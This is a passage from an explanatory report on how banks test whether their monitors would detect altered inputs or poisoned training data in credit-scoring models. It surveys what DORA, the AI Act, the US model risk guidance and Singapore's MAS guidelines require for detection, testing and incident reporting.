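They also objected that defences against altered inputs reduce accuracy and may be impossible to justify while no one is attacking. The 2026 experiment on Lending Club data weakens this objection, since hardening reduced accuracy only slightly there.

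A red-team exercise, in which a friendly team attacks a working system to test its defences, would be better evidence than a questionnaire. The nearest published equivalent for credit is the overdraft experiment at BGL BNP Paribas, but unlike a full exercise, it didn't test whether the bank's staff or monitors would have noticed the attack. Banks have good reasons to keep such results private, because a published list of missed attacks would help the next attacker. The lack of reports therefore doesn't mean that nobody runs these tests.

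### What the rules require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) comes closest to requiring evidence that a detector works. It has applied to banks and many other financial firms since January 2025. Article 10 requires firms to have mechanisms for promptly detecting anomalous activity, to set alert thresholds, and to test the mechanisms regularly. Firms must also report major computer incidents to their supervisor, sending a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major. Firms that supervisors select must undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years.

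DORA covers computer systems in general. It sets no minimum detection rate, and its list of suitable tests, which runs from vulnerability scans to penetration tests, doesn't mention altered inputs or poisoned data. According to *AI strategy*, a guide for financial institutions by the law firm Elvinger Hoss, an institution's framework for managing computer risk must take account of data poisoning and membership inference. That is a reasonable reading, since both are risks to a bank's systems. But a bank could test its network alarms thoroughly and still not know whether it would notice a poisoned training set. Senior management is responsible for such gaps. GRC Report's *AI Is Collapsing the Time Between Vulnerability & Attack, Luxembourg Regulator Warns* notes that the CSSF's notice connects late fixes and infrequent scans with DORA's rules on governance.

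Article 15(5) of the AI Act creates a duty to detect attacks, but it doesn't set a detection rate either.

US guidance on models is much less prescriptive. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other bank regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. It describes ongoing monitoring, which checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change, and outcomes analysis, which compares outputs with what later happened. It leaves the measures and alert levels to each bank and does not mention attacks. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers traditional statistical models, so a scorecard counts as a model in the United States even if it turns out not to be an "AI system" in the EU.

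Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The regulators plan to ask banks about their use of AI, which could provide the missing American figures.

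In the United States, a separate rule adopted in 2021 requires a bank to notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that it has had a serious computer-security incident, broadly one that materially disrupts its business or is likely to. Fifty false loans might not meet that description. As under DORA, the reporting period starts only after the bank has noticed something, so supervisors learn nothing from such rules about attacks that nobody detects.

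Singapore's new guidelines on AI risk are more specific to AI, but they are not yet in effect. MAS issued them in October 2026 for all financial institutions. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations as clear accountability, control of risks throughout a system's life, management of risks from other companies' AI, and effort in proportion to the risk; it does not list proof that a detector works.

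The oversight parts of Singapore's AI risk management guidelines take effect in October 2027 and those on life-cycle controls in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The later date matters more for detection. Testing and cybersecurity were among the life-cycle controls in the November 2025 draft, as Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) explains. The draft also named data poisoning as a risk, but Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025) describes this in connection with generative AI, which does not include credit scorecards.

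None of these texts specifies how much testing would be convincing. A lender could replay last year's applications through its monitors many times, adding a different simulated attack each time. If the monitors caught 20 attacks out of 20, the lender could be 95% confident that they catch at least 86% of attacks of that kind. If they also ran for 24 ordinary months without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as one false alarm every eight or nine months. A supervisor could ask for both numbers and a description of the simulated attacks, since catching 20 mass alterations would be no evidence that the monitors can catch an intruder who changes 50 files.
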